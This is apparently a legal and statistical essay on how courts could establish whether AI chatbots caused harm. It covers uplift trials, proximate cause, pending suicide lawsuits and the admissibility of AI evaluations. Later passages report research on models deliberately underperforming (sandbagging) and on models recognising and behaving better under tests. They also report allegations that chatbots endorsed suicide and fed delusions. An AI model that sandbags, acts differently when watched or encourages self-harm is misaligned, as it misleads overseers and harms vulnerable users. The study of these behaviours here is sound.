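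| Comparison | Without | With | Risk ratio | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-based trial, accuracy | 5% | 17% | 3.4 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Laboratory trial, three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0 | 1 |
| Laboratory trial, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Invented trial, against the safeguarded version | 8% | 17% | 2.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Invented trial, against the rival model | 16% | 17% | 1.06 | 0.06 | 1 |

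The cell-growing result is the only one with an upper bound below 1. The bound falls below 1 when p1 and p0 add up to more than 100 per cent, so a developer can use a trial to show that causation is unlikely only if the disputed step is easy enough that many people succeed without the model. If 70 of 100 people managed a step without the chatbot and 75 of 100 managed it with the chatbot, at most 30 of the 75 could owe their success to it, and the probability of causation would be no higher than 0.40.

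### Odds ratio and risk ratio

An expert who uses an odds ratio instead of a risk ratio in the formula gets the wrong probability. For the computer-based trial, using the headline odds ratio of 4.16 instead of the risk ratio of 3.4 would raise the lower bound on the probability of causation from 0.71 to 0.76.

That error is harmless here because both figures are above one half, but it can change the outcome when success is common. In the earlier example of a model that raises success from 50 to 80 per cent, using the odds ratio would give a probability of at least 0.75, but the correct bounds are 0.375 and 0.625.

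Lawyers will often see odds ratios. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) points out that studies that start from people who already have the illness and look back at their exposure cannot yield a risk ratio. A study that compared chatbot use among past attackers and other people would have the same limitation.

### What a null trial leaves open

For the three core tasks of the laboratory trial, the bounds run from 0 to 1, so they rule nothing out. The lower bound is 0 because the success rate was slightly lower with models. The upper bound can be as high as 1 because a trial measures only the net effect. If a model helps ten people succeed and causes ten others to fail, the success rate stays the same, even though the ten it helped would have failed without it.

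If the true success rates with and without the model are equal, causation is more likely than not only if the model causes more than half of the people who would have succeeded without it to fail. If the true risk ratio (RR) is 1.42, the laboratory trial's pooled estimate, the model would have to cause more than 29 per cent of them to fail. In general, the share must exceed 1 − RR/2.

Some harm of this kind is plausible. Hong and colleagues report that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Those errors might well have caused a careful person who would otherwise have read a textbook to fail, but half seems a high proportion of such people to have failed for this reason.

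The probability of causation equals its lower bound if the model never makes anyone fail who would have succeeded without it, an assumption called monotonicity. A developer facing a ratio below 2 therefore wants the court to believe that its chatbot never made a capable user fail, and the plaintiff wants evidence that it often did, which reverses their usual positions. No experiment can settle whether monotonicity holds, because that depends on what the same person would have done both with and without the model.

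A null trial is evidence against causation, and the strength of that evidence depends on the trial's precision and on how often the model misleads people. It does not prove that the model made no difference to this attacker, who may have been one of the few it helped.

### Whether the attacker resembles the volunteers

Everything so far treats the attacker as if he had been in the trial. Dawid and colleagues set out what an expert has to establish before doing that:

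1. Among trial participants who share the person's known characteristics, those with and without the exposure are otherwise alike. Random assignment takes care of this.
2. The expert knows enough about the person that his choosing the exposure reveals nothing more about how he would have fared.
3. Given those characteristics, he is comparable with the participants.

They warn that all this holds only in special circumstances and needs detailed justification.

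The condition about choosing is easy to overlook. In their example, a woman called Ann takes an aspirin for a headache. An onlooker who sees her take it may infer that the headache is bad, and so less likely to have cleared up anyway. Likewise, a man who turns to a chatbot after a week of fruitless searching would probably have kept failing without it, while one who opens it out of habit might have managed on his own. The same problem weakens any comparison of suicide rates between heavy chatbot users and other people, because despair may drive some people to talk to a chatbot for hours.

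Without this condition, a trial alone sets no limits on the probability. Tian and Pearl show that data on people who chose their own treatment can sometimes restore those limits, and that the result may be surprising. In their invented drug trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it, so the attributable fraction is only 12.5 per cent. Among 2,000 patients who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who did not.

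The trial implies that 28 of those 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so the drug must have killed both of the users who died, and the probability of causation is 1. The numbers are contrived, and attempted station poisonings are far too rare to produce similar ones, but the example shows that an expert cannot take the probability for a self-selected user directly from a trial.

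A separate difficulty is that the person in the case may not be comparable with the volunteers. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, explain that the strength of a cause depends on how common its companion causes are, meaning the other conditions it needs to produce the effect. A chatbot's instructions are useful only to someone who also has the equipment, time and dexterity to follow them. The volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory, so the ratio measured there could be too high or too low for a man working in his kitchen.

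Uplift probably also varies with skill, although the evidence is limited. In the cell-growing task, Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in the models' effect by reasoning ability, biology experience or previous use of AI, but the trial was too small to rule out large differences.

In toxic-tort cases, a plaintiff whose ratio is too low sometimes argues that she received a larger dose than the people in the study. The commuter might make a similar argument if the attacker used the chatbot all day. The laboratory trial offers little support for it, because participants who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed.

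### From a right answer to a harm

The 17 and 5 per cent in the computer-based trial are rates of correct answers to biology questions. The figure of 0.71 therefore means that at least 71 per cent of the correct answers given with a model would have been wrong or missing without it. It is not the probability that a model caused a harm, because no one in the trial harmed anyone.

To get from there to the attack, the commuter also has to show that the attacker would have failed altogether without that answer. If there is a 70 per cent chance that he would have, the combined figure is 0.71 × 0.70, or just under one half, and she is back below the standard. (Because 0.71 is a lower bound, the true figure could be higher.)

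The choice of question matters as much. In the same trial, the Virology Capabilities Test gives a lower bound of about 0.82, the long-form virology task gives zero, and on one of the coding tasks nobody in either group scored. If the attacker needed help with one particular step, an expert who quotes the overall average obscures most of what the trial can contribute.

There may also be doubt about whether he used the model at all. To account for this, Dawid and colleagues also multiply the lower bound by the probability that he used it. If the evidence makes it 65 per cent likely that he did, a lower bound of 0.71 falls to 0.46.

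The choice of baseline can also change the answer, as the table shows. In the invented trial, the lower bound on the probability of causation is 0.71 when the defendant's chatbot is compared with a search engine, 0.53 when it is compared with the safeguarded version and 0.06 when it is compared with the rival. If half of the volunteers who encountered the safeguard had switched to the rival, the bound of 0.53 would have fallen to 0.29.

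Statistics cannot settle which of these comparisons to use. When public authorities sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers, the companies could have replied that smokers save public money by dying early. Dawid and colleagues note that courts have usually refused to hear that defence and have instead imagined people living just as long in better health. Whether a developer may rely on a rival's carelessness is a similar policy choice.

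### Intervals that straddle the threshold

The bounds are calculated as if the success rates were known exactly, but the rates are always estimates. In the computer-based trial, this uncertainty does not change the conclusion much. If the 5 per cent baseline is held fixed, the reported interval for the odds ratio corresponds to risk ratios from about 2.4 to 5.3, and so to lower bounds from 0.59 to 0.81, all above one half. The trial was only partly randomised, which is a further source of doubt.

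The laboratory trial is less helpful to either side. Its pooled risk ratio of 1.42 gives a lower bound of 0.30 on the probability of causation, but the interval around the ratio runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the bound could be anything from 0 to 0.62. These figures, rather than the 85.5 per cent probability that models help at all, are relevant to a single attacker.

In the comparison most relevant to the commuter, which is with the safeguarded chatbot, the observed ratio is 2.1. With 100 people in each group, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.96 to 4.7. Raising the bottom of that interval to 2 with the same success rates would require about 17,000 people per group, a larger study than any plaintiff would fund.

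It isn't obvious that she should have to. The civil standard is "more likely than not", while a 95 per cent interval reflects a much stricter convention. Sanders and colleagues accept that some courts relax the threshold because nobody knows the true ratio exactly. But they think a ratio above 2 is less persuasive if it comes from a single study, or if the interval from all the studies together extends well below 2, and both would be true of her expert's evidence.

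### Evidence about the particular user

Knowing more about the attacker can narrow the bounds, provided the trial recorded the same characteristics. In an example from *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017), 36 per cent of patients recover with a treatment and 18 per cent without it, so the lower bound is 0.5. Half of the patients have a certain trait. Among them, the recovery rates are 60 per cent with treatment and 12 per cent without, which raises the lower bound to 0.8. Among the other patients, the rates are 12 and 24 per cent, and the lower bound drops to zero.

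Measuring the trait in the trial tightens the bound to 0.67 even if nobody knows whether the person in the case has it. So the volunteers' skills and habits are worth recording even when the attacker's are unknown. But each subgroup is smaller than the whole trial, which widens the intervals.

Studies can also record intermediate steps, such as whether a volunteer produced a workable plan. When nobody knows whether the person in the case completed the step, this information can lower the upper bound on the probability of causation but never raises the lower one. In one of the paper's examples, it narrows the range from between 0.60 and 1 to between 0.60 and 0.76. Such data are therefore more useful to a developer than to a plaintiff.

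Many trials will grade progress on a scale or compare several models at once, rather than recording only success or failure in two groups. Shu and Li prove a single formula for the best possible bounds in all such cases in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026), and mention legal attribution as one use.

Much of the best evidence comes from the facts of the case rather than from statistics. The attacker's search history and any accounts with rival AI companies can show which volunteers he resembles. For example, if he searched ten times for a step without success before the chatbot explained it, he would resemble people who rarely succeed alone. If an odd mistake in the chatbot's answer reappears in the attack, that is close to proof that he relied on the answer, but it doesn't show that he would have failed without it.

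The mother has no trial to start from, so she has no bounds to narrow, but she can still use the logic against one common argument. As Sanders and colleagues point out, a death can have several but-for causes, so their probabilities can add up to more than 100 per cent. A defence expert might overlook this and argue that, because the daughter's depression was 70 per cent likely to have caused the death, the chatbot was at most 30 per cent likely to have caused it.

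### What an expert could defend

The commuter's expert could use the computer-based trial to defend the claim that, among novices like the participants, most correct answers to such questions depended on the models, but not the claim that there is a 71 per cent chance that the chatbot caused the attack. To come closer to an estimate for this attack, she would need a trial with the right baseline and step, and evidence from the log that the attacker resembled the trial's participants. Even then, she should give the jury a range and list the assumptions behind it.

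The developer's expert could say that the laboratory trial found no reliable evidence that models help novices complete the whole sequence. He could add that, if models rarely mislead people who would otherwise succeed, the trial's best estimates point to a probability of causation below one half. He should not say that the trial proves the chatbot made no difference.

Dawid and colleagues end *The Probability of Causation* by sympathizing with a judge who learns that the probability of causation lies between 0.4 and 0.8. A plaintiff who has only that range has probably not met her burden, since the probability could be below one half. Her case would then depend on the chat log and the witnesses.

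## Human decisions between the model's output and the injury

A plaintiff must show that the defendant's carelessness was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a but-for cause that is connected to the harm in the right way for the law to hold the defendant responsible. The commuter could prove that the attacker in the railway station would have failed without the chatbot and still lose her case, because the attacker chose to release the poison. In the mother's case, her daughter made the last decision.

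Courts usually ask whether the harm was of the kind that made the conduct careless. Suppose a developer leaves out a filter on advice about poisons, and a user trips on a kerb while reading the chatbot's long answer about a poison. The missing filter may be a but-for cause of the fall, since a refusal would have been shorter. But the risk of falls isn't what made it careless to leave out the filter, so the developer is not liable for the fall.

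### Crimes by other people

A superseding cause is a later event, often another person's act, that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. Deliberate crimes are the standard example, but a crime does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who ignores a broken lock can't escape liability merely because a burglar chose to walk in. California's pattern jury instruction requires the defendant to prove that it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone would be likely to exploit the situation to commit this type of crime.

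The exception fits the commuter's case well. A developer installs a filter against help with poisoning because some users may want to poison people, so it can hardly claim that a poisoning was unforeseeable, especially if it measured the danger in its own tests before release.

Two California decisions about older media are useful comparisons. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a cash prize to listeners who could find a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to catch him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because the contest had made reckless driving foreseeable. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who shot himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne sued over the lyrics and lost. The appeals court relied partly on free speech, but it also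 distinguished the radio contest because Osbourne had recorded the music years earlier and was not urging a particular listener to act in real time. A chatbot responds to a particular person in real time, so it is more like the radio contest in this respect.

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a murder manual whose instructions a hired killer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended criminals to use the book, a concession an AI developer is unlikely to make.

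### Suicide

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, with two exceptions. The first applied when the defendant had custody of the person, as a jail or psychiatric hospital does. The second applied when the defendant's wrong caused a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse to commit suicide. A California appeals court adopted the second exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960).

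Under *Tate*, the mother needs evidence that her daughter was very ill at the end, because a clear-headed choice would break the chain of causation. But the more ill her daughter was before she used the chatbot, the easier it is for the developer to argue that she would have died anyway. The mother's best argument is probably that the chatbot turned an illness her daughter was living with into one she could not control.

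She could also argue that a crisis safeguard exists to prevent suicide, as the lock exists to prevent burglary. It is unclear whether California courts would accept this argument against a company that had no custody of the user.

English law is more favourable to claimants. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a factory worker became severely depressed after a machine nearly killed him, and took his own life almost six years later. The House of Lords held his employer liable because, although the worker had known what he was doing, the depression caused by the accident had impaired his judgement.

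### The pending lawsuits

As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused a death. Courts have so far ruled on pleadings and procedure, so the chatbots' conduct described below is alleged.

When OpenAI answered the Raine family's complaint in November 2025, it said a full reading of Adam's chats shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", Bloomberg Law reported. The company cited the suicidal thoughts he had before he used the chatbot and the safety tests the model passed before release. It also blamed his misuse of the product.

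These points are relevant to different legal issues. The man's earlier illness is relevant to whether he would have died anyway, and the misuse argument is close to a superseding-cause defence. The safety tests are mainly evidence that the company took care. Good results on test conversations suggest that the model usually responded well, but they can't establish that it responded well to him. His family has the transcripts, which show how it did respond.

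The Raine suit is now part of the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, which a San Francisco judge grouped on 30 January 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 suits, and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves. They also allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequately testing the effect of its "sycophantic design" on mental health. The suits are still in pretrial, with no public ruling on causation. Grouping them lets the parties share evidence and settle common legal questions, but each plaintiff will still have to prove what happened to the particular person in their case.

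Four of the plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of breaking a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. If a court found that OpenAI broke this law, the finding would help the plaintiffs prove negligence. It would also be odd to treat suicide as a superseding cause when the law exists to prevent it. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the violation led to the deaths, and it would be difficult to show that a chatbot, or a company that did not know what its chatbot was writing, acted deliberately.

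*Lyons v. OpenAI* concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. His estate alleges that over hundreds of hours ChatGPT confirmed his paranoid beliefs and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. His mother's estate has filed a separate suit, which is in the San Francisco group.

In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the federal case or pause it for the state case. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused the killing is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the suicide, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He decided only that the case could go ahead alongside the state suit, and did not address whether the estate can prove causation. Hagens Berman, the law firm for Soelberg's estate, accurately lists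 the case as active and the motion to dismiss as denied.

The difference between the deaths also matters for superseding cause. For OpenAI, the killing was a third party's crime and the suicide was the user's own act, so a jury could hold it responsible for one death but not the other.

The estate claims that neither death would have occurred but for Soelberg's "relationship" with ChatGPT. This claim rests on a comparison with a world in which he never used it. Under tortious-aspect causation, the estate will instead need to compare what happened with a world in which he used a chatbot that did not feed his delusions. The estate's own lawyers also say that his mental health had been declining since 2018, with unsafe drinking and suicidal acts, which is a rival explanation for the deaths.

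In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother alleged that her son died by suicide because of his conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let several claims proceed, including wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide that question.

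No ruling has appeared on OpenAI's request to dismiss the suit over the Florida State University shooting. Law360 reported that OpenAI says it did not know the gunman's plans, an argument that would also support a superseding-cause defence. The plaintiff probably does not have to show that OpenAI foresaw this particular plan, but she does have to show more than that some users are violent.

A stalking victim in California makes a stronger allegation, that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. If she can prove that, OpenAI will have a much harder time arguing that his conduct was unforeseeable.

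### Proving what conversations did to someone's mind

The suicide cases depend on a medical question as well as a legal one. To prove general causation, the mother's expert would need studies showing that conversations with a chatbot can make vulnerable people suicidal, or more suicidal than they already were. Studies that measure the same people repeatedly would be more useful than a single survey because they can show whether heavy use or low mood came first.

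Some of the best evidence may be in the developers' own files. Software companies often give a new version to a random share of their users before releasing it to everyone. If a developer did this with a more flattering model or a new crisis safeguard, comparing the users who received it with those who did not would be close to a randomised trial. An expert could analyse the existing data without unethically assigning anyone to a harmful chatbot.

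Even then, deaths are too rare to be a practical outcome to measure. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, researchers would need to follow roughly 170,000 people in each group for a year. They would more likely measure how often users express hopelessness or an intention to harm themselves. The expert would then need evidence that a change in those measures leads to more deaths.

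Proving specific causation requires reconstructing the daughter's own history. A psychiatrist would read her medical records, interview her family and compare both with the chat log. The most persuasive pattern would be a depression that had been stable for years, worsened within weeks of the first long conversations and eased whenever she was away from the chatbot. Suicidal thoughts that began before she used it would not defeat the claim, because the chatbot could have made them worse, but they would make but-for causation harder to prove.

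The psychiatrist must also address rival explanations, such as a bereavement, a change of medication or bullying. The psychiatrist need not rule them out entirely, because an injury can have more than one but-for cause. If the daughter lost her job in the same week that the conversations turned dark, timing alone can't separate their effects, so what she wrote to the chatbot about each becomes important.

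### The social media trials

In the nearest precedent, young people allege that the design of platforms such as Instagram addicted them and damaged their mental health. In September 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles allowed 10 of the plaintiffs' 11 experts on general causation to testify (Bronstad, 2025, *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*).

The companies then asked Kuhl to reject the claims of one plaintiff, known as K.G.M., without a trial. TikTok's owner argued that she had mental health problems before she used its app, and Snap argued that her records documented many other causes. Kuhl refused in November 2025 (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025). She held that the jury should decide whether later use had added to an existing illness.

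The evidence of causation included an expert's opinion that features such as endless scrolling can cause this kind of harm. K.G.M. also testified that social media had contributed to her anxiety and depression. Kuhl reasoned that a jury could find that Snapchat's features had caused K.G.M.'s harms, because she had used the app and its features could cause harms like hers.

That is a short step from general to specific causation, and a stricter court might require an expert to try to rule out other plausible causes before a chatbot claim could reach a jury. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users' Authority to Testify on Distress* reports that Kuhl had also asked at a hearing whether ordinary users might testify that social media caused some of their distress if she excluded the experts. Bloomberg Law's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025) reports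 that at another hearing, in October 2025, a defence lawyer insisted that only an expert can identify the medical cause of an injury. A daughter who has died cannot testify, so her mother would have to rely on her messages.

K.G.M. also claimed that the companies should have warned users. Her mother had testified that she would never have given K.G.M. a phone if she had known the dangers, and Kuhl thought this was enough for a jury to consider. Such testimony is easy to give in hindsight, and it is less useful when the user was an adult and the parent had no say.

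In March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., according to Fortune (2026). Ten of the twelve jurors agreed, one more than California requires. MLex reported that they awarded $3 million in compensation, of which Meta was to pay $2.1 million, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict and found the evidence of causation sufficient, according to *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement by Social Media Victims Law Center, whose lawyers were on the winning side. Meta has appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

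Other rulings have favoured each side. In April 2026, Kuhl let jurors hear evidence of alternative causes, including sexual assault, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). Families suing over a chatbot will probably face similarly painful questions. In the parallel federal litigation, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred defence experts from testifying that social media isn't harmful for children, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026).

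K.G.M.'s case is still the only one of the Los Angeles suits known to have reached a verdict. A Florida teenager dropped his claim against Meta in July 2026 after the other companies had settled (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026). Meta settled with a plaintiff during another trial in October (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026), and Snap settled days later (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026).

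One verdict, now under appeal, is weak support for a chatbot case. K.G.M. is alive, so her jury did not have to consider whether a suicide broke the chain of causation. Research on chatbots is also newer and scarcer than research on social media. But the chatbot plaintiffs have an easier task in one respect, because OpenAI can't blame other users for what ChatGPT wrote. Meta and Google argued that K.G.M.'s harm came from other users' posts.

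### How lay people assign causation

Jurors bring their own sense of what counts as a cause. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies of how British and American adults recruited online make this judgment. In each study, participants read about a fictional theft from bank accounts in which a person and an AI system both played a part. They rated from 0 to 100 how far each one caused the loss. They also rated blame, foreseeability and how likely the loss would have been without each one's contribution. The first study had 50 participants, and the others had about 160 each.

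| What happened in the story | Causal rating of the human | Causal rating of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 84 | 56 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 93 | 27 |

When a human and an AI both meant to commit the theft, participants saw the human as the greater cause, whichever of them gave the order. Participants saw the AI as the greater cause only when it alone chose to hack.

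Participants were in effect applying the but-for test when they judged how likely the loss would have been without each contribution. When the human ordered the hacking, they put the likelihood of the theft at 24 out of 100 without the human and 22 without the AI, but they still rated the human much higher as a cause. Jurors might likewise accept that a chatbot was a but-for cause of an attack and still feel that the attacker was the real cause. That would favour the developer, unless the judge's instructions persuade jurors that an injury can have more than one legal cause.

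Another of the studies added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the developer found in security tests that the system could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. Participants rated the developer as highly causal in both versions, with no significant difference between them. Mentioning the developer also lowered the ratings of the human user but barely changed those of the AI.

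So a plaintiff has good reason to focus on the company's decisions, and a company that skipped its tests may look no better to jurors than one that ignored the results. Carro and Lagnado did not include a developer that tested carefully and found nothing, which is how OpenAI presents itself in the Raine case.

These ratings are limited evidence of how a real jury would decide. The participants saw no evidence, received no instructions from a judge and did not deliberate. The story they read was about theft and told them exactly what each party had done. In the rows closest to a chatbot case, the AI started the matter by giving an order that a human carried out, whereas the commuter's attacker had made up his mind before he asked for help. None of the studies involved a person in despair, whom jurors may see as much less free than a thief. The results are better evidence about harm that an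 AI agent does itself.

### When the AI agent does the harm

An AI agent can cause harm without any later human choice. In Weil's example, a user asks an agent to start a profitable business, and it steals people's identities. The user did not choose the theft, and the law does not treat an AI system as a person whose crime could relieve someone else of liability. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still contest causation and foreseeability.

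This makes replay much more useful as evidence. In the earlier example, the safeguard would have made at least 92 per cent of the chatbot's harmful replies harmless, but the replay did not show what the attacker would have done next. If the runs had recorded an agent emptying a stranger's bank account, the expert would not have to guess how an attacker would react, and 92 per cent would be close to a lower bound on the probability of causation for the theft itself. The expert would need to let each run continue to the end of the task, because an agent that meets an obstacle may try another route.

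Human decisions can still matter earlier. If the user ordered the theft, a deliberate crime again comes between the developer's release of the model and the loss. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's studies blamed the human most in that situation. The business that deployed the agent may also have switched off a safeguard or given the agent access it did not need. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, for example, the institute had connected the agents to the internet, and Anthropic had built the model that behaved worst. Someone injured by that agent could have sued either, and each could have blamed the other's decision.

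## Whether evaluation evidence meets the tests for expert testimony

Suppose the commuter's expert wants to show a jury the chatbot's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions), a replay of the attacker's conversation, and an uplift trial with the right baseline. In federal court, the judge must first decide whether the expert's testimony about each is reliable enough under Rule 702. Judges often start with the five *Daubert* factors, and the three kinds of evidence have different weaknesses under them.

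### Whether an opponent could repeat the test

Under *Daubert*, a judge first considers whether the expert's claim can be tested. Replay evidence is strongest on this factor. If the commuter's expert got 150 harmful replies in 200 runs, the developer's expert can load the same weights and settings and run the conversation another 200 times. The wording of the replies will vary, but if the true rate of harmful replies is 75 per cent, the rates in two such experiments will be within about 8.5 percentage points of each other 95 times in 100. If the developer's expert gets only 100 harmful replies, chance is not a plausible explanation. The experts probably set up the model or graded the replies differently, and the judge can order both to disclose their methods.

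Re-running a model with the same random numbers is weaker on this factor, because of the untestable assumption behind that method.

Benchmark scores are often hard to reproduce. Developers keep some questions private so that models can't learn the answers in training, and questions about weapons may be dangerous to publish. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that the reports developers publish with new models frequently omit basic details of method. In one example, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in a public benchmark about laboratory protocols with open-ended ones. That made the test harder and more realistic, but an outsider's score on the public version would not be comparable to OpenAI's. Even a detailed report may not allow an outsider to reproduce a score, because the developer may have tested a private version of the model.

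McCaslin and colleagues suggest that when details are too dangerous to publish, the developer show them to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and print a statement from that body in its report. This is a reasonable way to reassure the public, but in court the opposing expert needs to criticise the questions herself. A protective order that lets her see the questions but not share them would be better.

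Under *Daubert*, courts consider whether a claim can be tested, and the claim that a model raises people's success rate clearly can be. *Daubert* doesn't require anyone to repeat the test, and nobody is going to repeat an eight-week laboratory trial for a lawsuit. The practical substitute is to give the other side the protocol, the raw results and the participants' chat logs, so that its statistician can redo the analysis.

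### Peer review and publication

The Supreme Court said in *Daubert* that publication is not essential for admissibility. When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, Judge Kozinski gave considerable weight to whether the experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit. If they had not, he wanted peer review or some other objective sign that they had followed a scientific method.

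Published uplift trials have an advantage over anything a lawyer commissions, because researchers ran them without any particular victim in mind. A replay of one person's conversation with the model is always done for a lawsuit, and no journal will have refereed it. The expert can partly compensate by filing her plan before she starts, including the number of runs and the definition of a harmful reply. Otherwise the developer's lawyer will ask how many versions of the test she tried before she found one that helped the plaintiff.

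A developer that defends itself with its own benchmark scores has a similar problem. McCaslin and colleagues point out that model reports look like scientific papers but often fall short of the standards that make such papers credible. They add that in-house teams and outside evaluators often work under intense time pressure before a release, which makes mistakes more likely.

### Four sources of error

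*Daubert*'s third factor, the known or potential rate of error, is easier to apply to a fingerprint examiner, who is either right or wrong about a match, than to a test of an AI model. Such a test can go wrong in at least four ways, and an expert can reliably quantify only two of them.

**Sampling error** is the easiest kind of error to calculate. If a model answers 180 of 200 questions correctly, its score is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 85 to 93. This calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose instead that they come in 40 groups of five, each about the same passage, and that results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then three times as large (1 + 4 × 0.5), and the interval widens from about 8 points to about 14. An expert who ignores the grouping will overstate the precision of the score.

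**Grading error** is also measurable if people who know the subject check a sample of the grades. Take the invented replay from earlier, where graders marked 75 per cent of replies as harmful without the safeguard and 6 per cent with it. Suppose a check shows that the graders wrongly mark 4 per cent of harmless replies as harmful and miss 10 per cent of the harmful ones. The corrected rate is:

(observed rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

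This gives about 83 per cent without the safeguard and 2 per cent with it, so the gap widens from 69 points to 80. Grading mistakes that are equally common in both conditions make a safeguard look less effective than it is. Mistakes that are more common in one condition than the other can distort the result in either direction, so graders should not know which condition they are marking.

Many evaluators now use another AI model to grade replies. An expert who does so should have people grade some of the same replies and report how often the human and AI graders agree.

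Weak elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers of a model report often cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits, weak elicitation, or safeguards that nobody tried hard to defeat.

There is no standard formula for estimating how much ability a tester missed. A tester can add tools and then extra training in stages, and report whether the score levels off. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder case, in which one team trained some models to underperform deliberately and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Training the models on correct examples of the task did recover the hidden ability. An expert could use models with deliberately hidden abilities to measure how often her own methods find them, although an ability hidden on purpose may differ from one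 that a tester overlooked.

**Recognition of tests** mainly affects tendency tests. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would with a real user. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means that it would rate a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real conversation about 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

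Those figures measure whether models can recognise a test when researchers ask them to. A court needs to know how much recognition changes their behaviour. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in 2 per cent of simulated crises, but recognises half of them as tests and never does so in that half. Its rate in the other half is 4 per cent, which is the better estimate for real users. If it recognises nine in ten, its rate in the rest is 20 per cent. An expert can rarely know which of these figures is right, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

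A replay of a real conversation mostly avoids this problem because the model receives the original text, with no added signs that it is being tested. That advantage disappears if the expert simulates the responses of websites or other people, as in the Mythos 5 re-runs.

An uplift trial also has sampling and grading error. An expert can describe but not quantify most of its other threats to validity, such as secret use of AI by the control group. Judges do not usually insist on a single error rate. They are more likely to exclude an expert who never considered error than one who gives figures for sampling and grading error and candidly describes the other threats.

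### What the STREAM standard requires

The fourth factor is whether there are standards that control how people use the technique. For benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, the most detailed candidate is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues wrote after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It asks a model report for information under six headings:

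- **Threat relevance:** which danger the test is about, what result would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question with a response.
- **Construction and grading:** how many questions there were, what type they were, who or what graded the answers, and how well the graders agreed.
- **Elicitation:** the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were switched on, and the methods testers used to bring out its ability.
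- **Model performance:** average or best scores, the number of runs, the statistical uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline performance:** how people did on the same test, or why the developer did not compare the model with people.
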